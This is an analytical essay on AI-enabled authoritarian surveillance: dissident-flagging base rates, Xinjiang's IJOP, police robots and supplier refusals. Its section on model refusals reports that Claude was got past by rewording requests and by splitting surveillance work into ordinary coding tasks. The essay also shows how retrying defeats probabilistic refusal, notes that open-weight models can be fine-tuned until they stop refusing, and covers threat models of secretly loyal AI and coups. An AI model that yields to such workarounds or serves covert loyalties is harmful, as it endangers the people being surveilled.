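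Finally, somebody sets the score above which the police act. Some systems are much simpler. Sania and colleagues report that simple rules, rather than machine learning, decided whom the police detained in Xinjiang. In Moscow, many people who had joined past protests said that police arrested them before large holidays, when no protest was planned. Those arrests relied on a single signal, past protest, which is probably a fairly good predictor.

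### One hundred dissidents in a million people

Anastasopoulos and Lian call the choice of threshold for flagging someone as a likely dissenter "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". A low threshold flags many innocent people. These false positives overwhelm the police with useless alerts, and the treatment of the people flagged shows everyone else that obedience doesn't guarantee safety. A high threshold misses real opponents, and these false negatives give the ruler a false sense of calm.

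The dilemma is worst when the base rate, the share of the population that has the trait, is very low. If 100 people in a population of one million are dissidents, a test that correctly classifies 99 per cent of both dissidents and non-dissidents will flag 99 dissidents and 9,999 innocent people. Only about one in 102 of the people flagged is a dissident.

Moving the threshold changes both numbers. The table assumes that the scores of dissidents and of everyone else each follow a bell curve, with dissidents scoring higher on average. It compares this test with a weaker one that is right 80 per cent of the time at its balanced setting.

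| Innocents flagged | Dissidents found by the 99% test | Dissidents found by the 80% test |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 100 | 52 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 26 |
| 1,000 | 94 | 8 |
| 100 | 82 | 2 |

A ruler using the stronger test would face little dilemma, since many police states would accept flagging 100 innocent people to find 82 opponents. With the weaker test, the ruler would face a bad choice at every threshold.

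Better software can lower the error rate, so Anastasopoulos and Lian's claim that "no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic" holds only for a fixed error rate. A test that wrongly flagged one innocent person in a million would produce a list with about one mistake on it. How low the rate can go depends on how much the available signals reveal about a person.

The base rate also depends on what the state is looking for. If a fifth of the million privately reject the government, the 99 per cent test finds 198,000 of them and wrongly flags 8,000 others, so 96 per cent of the names are right. Even with the 80 per cent test, about half the names would be right. Organisers are much harder to identify this way than people who merely disbelieve, because they are rarer.

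### Checking the people on the list

A state can reduce false positives by retesting the people it flags. Suppose it gives the 10,098 flagged people a second test that is also right 99 per cent of the time and whose errors are independent of the first test's. About 98 dissidents and 100 innocent people would remain on the list. A third such test would leave about 97 dissidents and one innocent person. Each test multiplies the odds that a flagged person is a dissident by 99, so three tests are more than enough to overcome a base rate of one in 10,000.

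Real checks are not independent, partly because they often use the same evidence. For example, if the police have filed the teacher's calls under her brother's name because he registered her SIM card, every model that reads his file will repeat the mistake. Suppose 2,000 of the 9,999 false alarms come from such mistakes, which no further check of the same file can catch.

| Tests that must all agree | Dissidents on the list | Innocents, independent errors | Innocents, 2,000 shared errors |
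|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 9,999 | 9,999 |
| 2 | 98 | 100 | 2,080 |
| 3 | 97 | 1 | 2,001 |

If the tests share errors, about one person in 22 on the final list is a dissident. That is still almost five times the proportion after a single test, but a fourth or fifth test would add nothing.

Language models also tend to make the same mistakes, even when different companies built them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had picked at random. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors matched. The 60 per cent figure counts only questions that both models got wrong, so it isn't the chance that a second model repeats a false alarm.

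*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast the outcomes of 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The figure for human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. Taking a vote among models does not fix this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 per cent.

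A state learns more by collecting new evidence than by running another model on the old evidence. It could check where the suspect's phone was on the night of a meeting, read her friends' messages as well as hers, or have a software persona start a conversation with her. These sources produce different errors, so an innocent person is less likely to look guilty in all of them.

This kind of investigation used to be expensive, and Anastasopoulos and Lian rely on that when they argue that alerts would pile up waiting for human checks. In the earlier cost example, ten years of one person's chats came to about 15 million tokens. At $3 per million tokens, a larger model could read the chats of everyone on the first list for about $450,000. Human officers might be able to keep up too. If each case took one officer a day, 46 officers could clear the list in a year, and a country of 50 million would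 need about 2,300, a small fraction of the Stasi's staff.

Frequent scanning can increase false positives again. If the state scored everyone each month, with independent errors each time, and acted on any single alarm, it would flag more than 11 per cent of innocent people at least once in a year. Extra checks reduce false positives only if the police wait until the checks agree.

Investigation is much better at exposing hidden dissidents than at identifying future ones, because it cannot uncover a decision that a person has not yet made. Police can find out that a nurse is angry about her wages and that her cousin organises strikes, but whether she joins the next strike may depend on who else joins and what happens that week.

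### Why some errors would last

Anastasopoulos and Lian offer further reasons to expect lasting error. People change their behaviour once they know which signals the software uses. They cite Goodhart's law, economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once a government uses it for control. The state can retrain its software, but bureaucracies are slow to do so. Since March 2022 China has required major platforms to register recommendation algorithms that could affect public opinion, and a major update can trigger a security review.

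Dissidents can drop some of the signals that predict dissent more easily than others. They can easily switch to a new nickname for the president, but cutting off a friend or never attending a meeting means giving up the activity that the state wants to stop. A dissident who avoids detection by no longer meeting anyone makes the prediction wrong but also makes the government safer.

Frightened people also produce misleading data. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang tests this with an AI experiment and censorship data from China. Yang reports that AI censors less accurately as repression increases, especially in political crises, when a government most needs accuracy. Repression removes the examples of open criticism that the software would otherwise learn from, and more data of the same kind does not easily fix this.

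Data from freer countries does help. According to Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023), adding uncensored Chinese-language posts from Twitter made Yang's censorship software significantly more accurate. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers foreign data only a partial remedy, because people abroad use different language to discuss politics. Today's language models have already trained on large amounts of uncensored text, so they probably have some of this advantage. However, Yang measured how well software censors posts, which is easier than predicting what a person will do.

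The third reason is that officials manipulate the numbers. In a system that learns from police records, these distortions can become training labels. If a police station detains 50 people to meet a quota, the next version of the software will learn to classify similar people as dangerous. The police will then watch those people more closely and find more to record.

Outside testing could reveal such errors, but governments rarely allow it. Of the six systems that Sania and colleagues compared, only two had independent evaluations, and both were in democracies. One of them, Amsterdam's SlimmeCheck, scored welfare applications for possible fraud. The developers found that it was more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants, and the city shut it down after a series of bias audits. Nobody has published results from any pilot of IJOP, the policing platform in Xinjiang.

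### What researchers have measured

Published systems for predicting dissent fall well short of 99 per cent accuracy in tests, and most predict events rather than which people will dissent. In *From Seasonality to Semantics*, Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti (2026) used past roadblocks and six years of news headlines to forecast whether protesters would block major roads in Bolivia. They tested their system on 1,762 days, and each forecast used only information available beforehand. When forecasting a day ahead, the system gave a day with a roadblock a higher risk than a day without one 67.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

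The system looks less impressive when judged by the size of its errors. The researchers used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened, so lower is better. The system scored 0.220, and a version without the news scored 0.247. But roadblocks happened on roughly 40 per cent of days, so forecasting 40 per cent every day would have scored 0.24. Reading the news helped only a little. The task was also far easier than finding a rare dissident, because roadblocks were so common.

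Forecasts can do better once a protest movement is under way. *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of Repression and Mobilization in Bangladesh's July Revolution* (2025) fitted models to the 2024 uprising that brought down the government of Sheikh Hasina. The best model explained about 65 per cent of the variation in protest in data that had not been used to fit it. Because the uprising was so short, the paper avoided more complex models, which might have fitted chance patterns. Forecasting how an uprising is likely to escalate helps a government deploy its police but gives little warning that one is coming.

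The most direct test on individuals concerned a march in Britain for a second Brexit referendum. *Digital traces of offline mobilization* (2023) trained software on the tweets of 759 people, some of whom had attended, and it identified the attendees with 80 per cent accuracy. But the tweets came from the day of the march, when many attendees were arranging where to meet or announcing that they were there, so the software was mostly detecting a protest in progress. CREST's summary of the work, *Digital traces of offline mobilisation*, describes a digital footprint in the 24 hours around the event. In the previous year's tweets of 209 of these people, growing intensity about the issue did not predict who marched, but receiving more likes on posts about it did.

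Even when used only for detection, the method misses people who post nothing. *Faces in the crowd* compared protesters identified from Twitter with protesters surveyed at marches and found systematic differences between the two groups. Police who relied on Twitter to learn who protests would have a distorted picture.

Language models do better at inferring opinions. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o non-political posts by American users of two forums and asked whether each user was a Republican or a Democrat. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect result scores 1, the model reached about 0.80 for Reddit users and 0.69 for users of a debating site. It picked up on cultural references, such as mentions of Taylor Swift or Tesla. Half the users belonged to each party, so the test avoided the base-rate problem,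 and Americans can usually express their party preference without fear. Supporting a party is also very different from being willing to break the law.

Even if a state had a test for future dissidents that was right 80 per cent of the time, a list of 10,000 names from a population of a million would contain only about 26 of the 100 dissidents, as the earlier table shows. Security services may have better results that they do not publish, since they can see private messages and movements that these researchers could not.

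### How many innocents a ruler will punish

The calibration dilemma matters less to a ruler who doesn't mind punishing innocent people. Some institutions tolerate a high error rate even when mistakes can kill. Sania and colleagues cite investigative reports that Lavender, a system the Israeli military used to mark suspected militants in Gaza, had an error margin of 10 per cent. The military says its analysts verified the targets.

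Punishing innocent people may even be useful, because it frightens everyone else. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) models people as deciding how much dissent to express by weighing their wish to dissent and their boldness against the risk of punishment. In a model like this, people should be deterred by how much dissenting adds to their risk. With the 99 per cent test, an obedient citizen has a 1 per cent chance of punishment and a dissident has a 99 per cent chance, so obedience is by far the safer choice even though almost everyone the police punish is innocent. Even the weaker test, set to flag 1 per cent of innocents, makes a dissident 26 times as likely to be punished as anyone else.

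Purely random punishment should work less well, because it gives nobody a reason to obey. It might still keep people away from politics if they don't know it is random and try to guess what the victims did wrong. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this reliance on exaggerated powers the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates never know whether the guard is watching. They expect the bluff to fail as people see the software make mistakes.

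Mass punishment also creates opponents. If a state punishes 9,999 innocent people and each has ten close friends or relatives, about 100,000 people have a new grievance. Only one in 1,000 of them would have to turn against the government to replace the 100 dissidents it set out to find. A cancelled train ticket or a warning from a local officer will anger fewer people than a prison sentence, so a state with mild penalties can use a much lower threshold for acting on a prediction.

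### Threshold whiplash

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that rulers who cannot escape the dilemma swing between its two sides, tightening control until the public reacts and then loosening it abruptly. They call this "threshold whiplash", and their main example is China's zero-Covid policy. For nearly three years local officials enforced lockdowns, and the health code sent some people into quarantine by mistake, without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. Local officials also abused the health code, as the red codes in Henan showed.

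Protests against the controls spread across the country in November 2022. On 7 December the government announced their broadest easing since the pandemic began. It stopped describing a "people's war" against the virus in its messages and began to recommend self-care, and senior officials stressed that the latest variant had weakened.

This case shows that a state can impose an automated rule on a whole population for years and then have to abandon it within weeks. It is weaker evidence about predicting dissent, because the health code was supposed to measure infection. Its false positives also came on top of lockdowns that confined people whatever their code's colour. Anastasopoulos and Lian mention economic and administrative strain, and the Omicron variant spread so easily that each lockdown was harder to sustain than the last. The protests may have determined when the rule ended more than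 whether it did.

The government also did not loosen its control over dissent. While lifting the health rules, it detained or pressured some of the protesters and suppressed public discussion of what had happened. A state can deliberately adjust its political threshold separately. Moscow's arrests of past protesters before holidays, when officials expect trouble, tighten control for a few days at a time and require no public retreat afterwards.

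## Enforcement that needs no human cooperation

A list of suspects harms nobody until someone acts on it. The Stasi's staff did not act on theirs in the autumn of 1989, and soldiers and police under other rulers have refused outright to act.

### When soldiers and police refuse

In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Chenoweth and Stephan (2008) studied all 323 known major resistance campaigns from 1900 to 2006. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. They concluded that nonviolent campaigns are more likely to make a government's supporters, including its security forces, change sides.

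Chenoweth and Stephan (2016) wrote that nonviolent campaigns attract about 11 times as many participants as the average armed uprising, and that this causes shifts of power inside the regime. This explanation does not require protesters to win over their opponents. A crowd that large probably includes relatives and neighbours of the police sent to disperse it. In an interview with the Belfer Center, a Harvard research institute, Chenoweth traced the underlying idea to Gene Sharp, a theorist of nonviolent action. In this view a ruler has no power of his own and relies entirely on the obedience of people in several "pillars of support", such as the army, the civil service and business.

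*Why Nonviolence Works*, a web page that summarises this research, claims that defections make a nonviolent campaign 46 times more likely to succeed. This is probably a ratio of odds, because a ratio of success rates would mean that campaigns without defections succeed at most 2 per cent of the time. An odds ratio of 46 would raise a one-in-three chance of success to about 96 per cent. Even so, the figure overstates the effect of defections, because soldiers also abandon governments that are already falling.

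Soldiers sometimes hold back while the outcome is still undecided. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to take over the National Assembly. *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (Tokson, 2025) describes how staff and members of parliament barricaded the doors and pushed the soldiers back. An opposition spokeswoman grabbed a soldier's rifle, and he pulled it free and pointed it at her. She asked whether he was ashamed, and he backed down. The soldiers did not fire, and parliament voted against the decree that night.

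### The case that automation removes this check

Tokson, a law professor, argues that an automated force would have obeyed Yoon. Machines feel no shame, and a commander who controls them needs far fewer officers. In the extreme case, one person could dominate an area without human allies. Automation would also remove the employees who might document abuses or leak them to the press.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, extends the argument from the police to the whole state. Today even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through society. If AI systems and robots could do all these jobs, a head of state could make the machines loyal only to him. Strikes would lose their force because machines could do the strikers' work, and the ruler could eventually replace even the allies who helped him take power.

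Such a system could arise without anyone intending to build it. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government rushes to buy robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival power. The developers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, but never settle which comes first. When the two conflict, the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders.

Heather Roff, a scholar of autonomous weapons, had made a related argument on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. Rulers survive by paying a coalition of supporters, and the people who carry out violence are expensive supporters because they can change their minds. A ruler with automated weapons would not have to pay these people or fear their dissatisfaction, and could use the weapons to frighten the rest of the coalition into obeying.

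Forethought says its argument assumes AI much more capable than today's, able to outperform top human experts and control robots that fully replace soldiers. Tokson's argument requires much less. If a thousand officers with machines can do what ten thousand did before, a ruler can pick the thousand most loyal. How much of this is possible now depends on the kind of punishment.

### Penalties that software imposes

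An administrative penalty takes away access to something controlled by computer, such as train tickets or a bank account, and requires very few officials.

The red health codes that officials in Henan used against bank customers in 2022 are the clearest political example. A corruption scandal had caused a run on rural banks in the province, and customers who could not withdraw their savings planned to protest. Disciplinary authorities in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, later said that 1,317 depositors had received red codes, about two-thirds of them while outside the city. The authorities punished five officials.

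The codes delayed the protest but did not prevent it. On 10 July about a thousand depositors gathered outside the central bank's branch in Zhengzhou, where a large group of men, many in plain white shirts, beat some of them and dragged them away. A handful of officials had kept depositors off the trains, but clearing the street took many more people.

China's courts use a similar method against people who ignore court judgments, most of them debtors. Once a court blacklists someone, booking systems block that person from buying plane or high-speed rail tickets. By the end of 2018, according to official figures, these systems had blocked about 17.5 million attempts to buy plane tickets and 5.5 million to buy train tickets. Liu Hu, an investigative journalist, was blacklisted after losing a defamation case, and no ticket clerk could have quietly let him through.

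Democracies have used such penalties too. In February 2022 the Canadian government invoked emergency powers against truckers blockading Ottawa, and banks froze about 280 accounts without a court order for each. Bank employees froze the accounts using names the police supplied, so they could have refused. In January 2024 a federal judge ruled that the government was not justified in invoking those powers.

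Iran had less success enforcing its dress code, which requires women to cover their hair and body. After the "Woman, Life, Freedom" protests began in 2022, the government installed AI-driven street cameras to detect women who broke the code. If a camera recorded an uncovered woman in a car, the owner received a text warning and could lose the car after repeated offences. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that the cameras were already failing to stop women from disobeying before the uprising of January 2026. Parliament had passed a harsher law with heavier fines, but the government suspended it in December 2024, reportedly for fear of unrest.

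This failure happened because too many women accepted the risk, not because there were too few officers, since a camera can issue a million fines as easily as a thousand. Women who were still deciding could also see others going out uncovered. The government could have imposed penalties that people cannot ignore, such as freezing every offender's bank account, but this would have angered families and damaged businesses across the country. Administrative penalties therefore work best when a government wants to stop a few thousand people, as in Henan. They are a greater threat to organised groups, whose members need to travel, rent rooms and receive money, than to disobedience by millions.

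### Arrest, detention and killing

Physical force still needs people, mainly because police robots in late 2026 do more watching than fighting. According to Gulf News' *Dubai Police robot patrol can identify wanted people and vehicles* (2026), Dubai's driverless patrol car recognises wanted faces and number plates and alerts an operations room. Officers then make the arrest. Tokson describes Chinese robots that follow a wanted person until the police arrive, and others that knock suspects over or fire a net at them.

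American police robots depend even more on their operators. Police1's *San Diego approved to deploy new TAC-CAT* (2026) describes a vehicle that can break down doors and release gas, but an officer drives it remotely or from inside. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement plans to spend up to $2 million on remote-controlled robot dogs to inspect buildings before its agents enter. HuffPost Greece's *Ρομποτικοί σκύλοι στην υπηρεσία της ασφάλειας* prices them at about $75,000 each, so the money would buy 26 at most.

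In 2016, Dallas police killed a sniper during a standoff by using a robot to detonate explosives beside him, the first such killing by US police. Har and Lauer (2022), in *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’*, reported that city's decision to allow lethal robots, which it reversed within days after a public outcry. Guariglia (2026), in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, warns that no laws protect Americans from police who use armed drones and robots. This is slightly too sweeping, since Virginia, for example, bars its agencies from using weaponised drones, but most places have no such rule.

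*Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty*, published by Common Dreams, cites reports that Russia is using drones in Ukraine that can identify and strike a target without a human making the final decision. In July 2026 one of these drones hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. China has developed packs of robot dogs carrying rifles, and an American start-up was in talks to supply Israel's army with up to 1,000 humanoid robots for work in Gaza's tunnels, possibly including combat. In November 2026 human rights groups urged governments meeting in Geneva to start negotiating a treaty on such weapons.

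These machines are much closer to being able to kill people than to being able to arrest them. A drone only has to find a person and fire. To arrest someone, a machine has to restrain them without killing them, even if they struggle, then put them in a vehicle and take them to a cell. Detention then goes on for months. Suppose a government detains 10,000 protesters and needs one guard on duty for every 20. Covering each post day and night takes about five employees, so the prisons need about 2,500 guards, as well as cooks and doctors.

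A ruler whose police refused to act could therefore be left able to automate only the deadliest kind of force. Killing a crowd is likely to turn more of the population against him and would probably alarm the human officers he still needed, which is a reason to doubt that armed drones alone could replace a police force. This offers protesters much less reassurance, because Iran's government survived January 2026 by using human gunmen to kill crowds.

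### Who could still stop the machines

Even a heavily automated force depends on people who never face a protester. The table gives rough judgements of what would happen if almost everyone in each group refused to work.

| Group | What would stop | How soon | How a ruler could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote operators | Robots and drones that need steering | At once | Hire a few well-paid loyalists |
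| Jailers | Detention | At once | Fewer prisoners, or release with phone tracking |
| Maintenance crews | Drones, cameras and vehicles, as they break down | Days to months | Soldiers or foreign contractors |
| Software engineers | Repairs and new features | Weeks to months | AI coding tools |
| Chip suppliers | Expansion and replacement of computers | Years | Stockpiles, smuggling or older chips |
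| Model makers | Models that run on the maker's computers | At once | Open-weight models |

The share of people who would have to refuse matters more than their number. Suppose a ruler has 60,000 police and needs 50,000 to control the country. If just over 10,000 of them, about one in six, refuse, he no longer has enough. Now suppose robots let 500 operators do the same job, and 5,000 people in the country could learn it. More than 4,500 of them, or nine in ten, would have to refuse before he ran short.

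The robots' operators would also find it harder to change sides. A reader commenting under Roff's post points out that there would be fewer of them, working in a small number of places and leaving digital records of everything they did. A few armed loyalists could watch over many unarmed operators. Operators in an office would also never meet protesters face to face, as a soldier does when a woman grabs his rifle and asks if he is ashamed.

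Engineers with rare skills have more power to resist. If only 20 engineers understand the system and the ruler needs 15, six can cripple it by refusing to work, at least for a while. But a ruler can pay 20 people extremely well and hold their families hostage, and language models are making their skills less rare. In Mali, one consultant with a Claude subscription did the work of a team of engineers, so fewer people could object when he removed the check for a court order.

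Chip suppliers are hard to replace, but their refusal to sell takes effect too slowly to help people who are already protesting, because a government can keep using the computers it has for years. Denying it chips can limit what it builds next. US officials expect this to hold back the software Geedge wants for predicting dissidents.

### When the model refuses

An AI system could in principle refuse an order, as a reluctant officer might, because companies train models to turn down some requests. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes several attempts by security services to use Claude in which it refused only some of the time.

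Claude refused a Chinese police academy student's request for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the Chinese state's term for suppressing unrest. The student obtained a list of ten citizens for "control" only after rewording the request. In another Chinese case, Claude complied through many sessions and no safeguard intervened.

Claude's refusals left a different gap for the Iranian units. It refused their explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but often agreed to write the surveillance software, including the tool that harvested identities. A request to fix a browser extension looks much like ordinary programming, whatever its purpose. Dividing the work this way also helps rulers overcome people's scruples, since a clerk who would never arrest a neighbour may be willing to update a database.

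A model that refuses a request has no memory of the refusal when the user starts a new conversation, so the user can try again at much less risk than an officer who repeats an order to a conscript. If the model refused a given request 95 per cent of the time, and each attempt were independent, a user who tried 20 times would have a 64 per cent chance of success, and one who tried 60 times would have a 95 per cent chance. Real attempts are not independent, but users learn from each failure, which should make their later attempts more successful.

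Reliable refusal by an AI model would be stronger than any mutiny. Every copy of a model has the same training, so if the model would not help fire on a crowd, all the drones that relied on it would hold fire at once. The copies would not need to coordinate, whereas soldiers have to guess whether their comrades will also refuse. Forethought wants developers to use this by writing rules against helping with coups into the documents that define how their models behave, and by having independent groups test whether the models follow them.

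This protects people only if the ruler cannot alter or replace the model. Anthropic's ban on the Malian consultant did not shut down his platform, which runs on local models. Anyone who has a model's files can also train it further until it stops refusing. A government with an open-weight model and a few competent engineers can therefore remove the model's refusals, which it could never reliably do with its soldiers.

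### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Suppliers can refuse as well, and in 2026 the United States government tried to punish one that did. Anthropic provided Claude Gov, a version of its model for national security work, under a contract with the Pentagon. Anthropic's terms barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. From the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful uses".

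Mondaq's *Anthropic Prevails On Claims In The Northern District Of California* describes a February 2026 meeting at which Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would cut it off from military contractors. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic still refused. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth applied the label, which the government had previously used only for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026).

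The courts have so far divided. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the label was "illegal and baseless" and that the government had retaliated against the company for its public statements. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld, by a 2–1 vote, a second designation made under a different procurement law. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the majority held that this law concerns what a supplier does, not why it does it. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to hear the case.

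The appeals court's reasoning affects model refusals as well as contract terms. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a partisan commentary in favour of the ruling, says the court record describes Claude refusing some government requests about threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages that described violence. Pentagon officials argued that commanders could not be certain the model would do a lawful task when they needed it. Some of those refusals may well have been mistakes. But if the ruling stands, a government can treat a model that sometimes refuses requests as a defective product, and any supplier that wants military contracts has a reason to train its models not to refuse.

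Anthropic's refusal did not give it control over how the Pentagon used the model. Unlike with its commercial service, it cannot see how officials use Claude Gov or intervene if they misuse it. Its two limits therefore depended on the customer's promises and on what the model would refuse to do. The Pentagon could also look for another company, and a government needs only one that agrees. Guariglia's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) welcomes the California ruling but argues that Americans' privacy should not depend on which companies are willing to help, and that Congress should write the limits into law.

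Still, the dispute became public, a supplier kept its position for months, and a judge ruled against the president. A company in a dictatorship that refused the security services could expect no court hearing or press coverage. Refusal by suppliers is therefore most useful in democracies, where it is less needed, although it might delay a democratic government that was becoming authoritarian.

### New dangers for the ruler

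A ruler who replaces people with machines also takes on new risks. One is that false alarms, which would only waste a detective's time, become deaths when armed machines act on them. In a city of a million people, drones that wrongly identified one person in 1,000 as an attacker each day would shoot 1,000 innocent people a day. Having humans check each decision could prevent this, but would require bringing back the staff the machines replaced. Even a ruler indifferent to innocent deaths might object if his own officials were among the dead.

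Someone else could also take control of the machines. A plotter who wants to turn an army against its ruler has to persuade thousands of soldiers, any of whom might report him, but to turn an automated force he might need only the right password or a hidden instruction in the software. Forethought warns that the head of an AI company could train systems to be secretly loyal to him, and that they could pass security tests and act only after the military had deployed them. AI that is very good at hacking could also seize weapons that somebody else had bought.

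Surveillance systems have already proved easy to break into. The Russian espionage group in Anthropic's report found flaws in camera streaming services that gave it access to users' live video. It also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. A foreign enemy with this kind of access could read a ruler's files on his people, or change them so that the police arrested the ruler's supporters.

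Dictators have long protected themselves against their own armies by dividing them into rival forces, and they could do the same with machines. Forethought recommends that democracies buy military AI from several suppliers and that no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. A dictator could follow only the first recommendation. Several systems that checked each other would need more engineers and commanders, so he would have to trust some of the people he had hoped to do without. A cautious ruler may therefore keep many humans in his security forces even after machines could replace them.

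These dangers protect dissidents less than defection did. Soldiers who refused to fire in Seoul or Leipzig spared the crowd and weakened the government. A general or engineer who takes over an automated police force removes the ruler but keeps the cameras, files and drones, and needs the public's cooperation no more than the ruler did.

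## Xinjiang: what resistance persisted under data-driven policing

The closest real test of near-total surveillance is Xinjiang, a region of north-western China where about 13 million Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Turkic Muslims live. From late 2016 the authorities tried to collect data on everyone and detained huge numbers of people for lawful behaviour. The police database behind this, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), flagged people for investigation, but human officials made the arrests and ran the camps. Xinjiang is therefore much better evidence about surveillance than about automated enforcement.

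The government presented the campaign as counter-terrorism. Nearly 200 people died in riots in the regional capital, Ürümqi, in 2009, and Uyghur attackers killed dozens of travellers at Kunming railway station in 2014. In 2016 Chen Quanguo, who had been the Communist Party secretary of Tibet, took the same post in Xinjiang and expanded the methods he had tried in Tibet.

### How IJOP chose people

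In early 2018 the advocacy group Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the phone app officials used to exchange information with IJOP, and a Berlin security company reverse-engineered it. The group's report, *China's Algorithms of Repression*, describes the tasks officials received through the app. Human Rights Watch had no password and never connected to the central database, so it had to infer much of what happened there.

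The database drew on cameras, some of which recognised faces, and on devices that logged nearby phones and computers. Checkpoints read people's identity cards and secretly collected their phones' identifying numbers. IJOP apparently also received data on electricity use and parcel deliveries. From July 2016, drivers had to swipe an identity card before buying petrol. Officials entered other details during home visits, including a person's height, blood type and political affiliation.

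Many of IJOP's flags came from simple rules. One required somebody to find out why if the person buying petrol was not the car's registered owner. Others flagged people whose phones had gone silent, who had stayed abroad "too long", or who had left their home area without permission. The app listed 51 suspicious internet tools, including WhatsApp and many VPNs. It also prompted officials to look into the relatives of anyone who had recently got a new phone number.

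If a farmer used an unusual amount of electricity, the app sent a local official the meter reading and the dates. The official questioned the farmer, picked an explanation from a menu (such as new appliances, building work or no explanation), and recorded whether the police should investigate further. At checkpoints, officers could also receive instructions from the app to hold someone for questioning or arrest them immediately.

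Officials then decided whom to detain, and Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) found no sign that prosecutors or courts took part. It analyses a leaked spreadsheet, the Aksu List, of more than 2,000 people whom IJOP had apparently flagged and whom officials sent to "political education" camps between 2016 and 2018. One woman was listed because she had received four calls from a foreign number, and when Human Rights Watch rang it, her sister answered. Others were listed for reciting the Quran, for repeatedly switching off their phones, or for being young and "untrustworthy". Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason in about a tenth of cases, but the list contains no accusation of violence against these people, and about four in five of them were only related to a suspect.

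By the standards of the calibration dilemma, this was a system with a very low threshold and little concern about false positives.

### One week in June 2017

In 2019, journalists published a set of secret Chinese documents as the China Cables. According to one of them, the Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017), IJOP sent local governments in southern Xinjiang the names of 24,412 suspicious people between 19 and 25 June. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the government's term for the camps, and placed 706 in criminal detention. They put 2,096 under surveillance and could not yet detain another 5,508.

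| Prefecture | Flagged | Sent to camps | Criminally detained | Share held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kashgar | 16,354 | 11,165 | 0 | 68% |
| Hotan | 3,282 | 2,475 | 542 | 92% |
| Aksu | 2,380 | 1,306 | 79 | 58% |
| Kezhou | 2,596 | 737 | 85 | 32% |

The bulletin's figures contain discrepancies of a few hundred, but these are too small to explain the differences between prefectures. A flag in Hotan was almost three times as likely to lead to detention as one in Kezhou. The people flagged in Hotan may have had worse records in the database, but it seems at least as likely that local officials treated the same kind of alert differently.

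Southern Xinjiang has roughly 10 million people, so IJOP flagged about one in 400 that week. At that pace, officials would have sent about 815,000 people to the camps in a year. The week may have been exceptional, but the annual figure is consistent with outside estimates that up to one million people were held at once, or that one to two million have been held at some point since 2017.

The bulletin also lists why some checks failed. Some people had moved away, some used phones registered in other names, and some carried identity documents belonging to other people, including the dead. Officials also found it awkward to act against civil servants and university students. The region's leaders ordered local governments to track down everyone they had missed.

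### The labour behind the software

IJOP needed an enormous workforce. Human Rights Watch reports that since 2014 Xinjiang has sent 200,000 officials and state employees to regularly visit and watch families. In *Imprisoning the open air* (2019), the anthropologist Darren Byler puts the number of non-Muslim civil servants and police behind the camp system at more than a million. Neighbourhood offices collected weekly reports from volunteer informants, who had quotas to meet. Densely populated areas had a small police station every 50 to 200 metres.

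The most intrusive part was a campaign called "Becoming Family". *Love through Fear*, by a Uyghur scholar using the pen name Musapir, describes how the state placed more than 1.2 million Han Chinese, China's ethnic majority, in Uyghur homes. They stayed at least five days every two months, judged the family's loyalty and how well they spoke Chinese, and reported anything suspicious. At 30 days a year each, 1.2 million people do the work of about 164,000 full-time staff working 220 days a year. This would be one for every 80 Turkic Muslims in the region, more than twice the Stasi's ratio of full-time staff to inhabitants.

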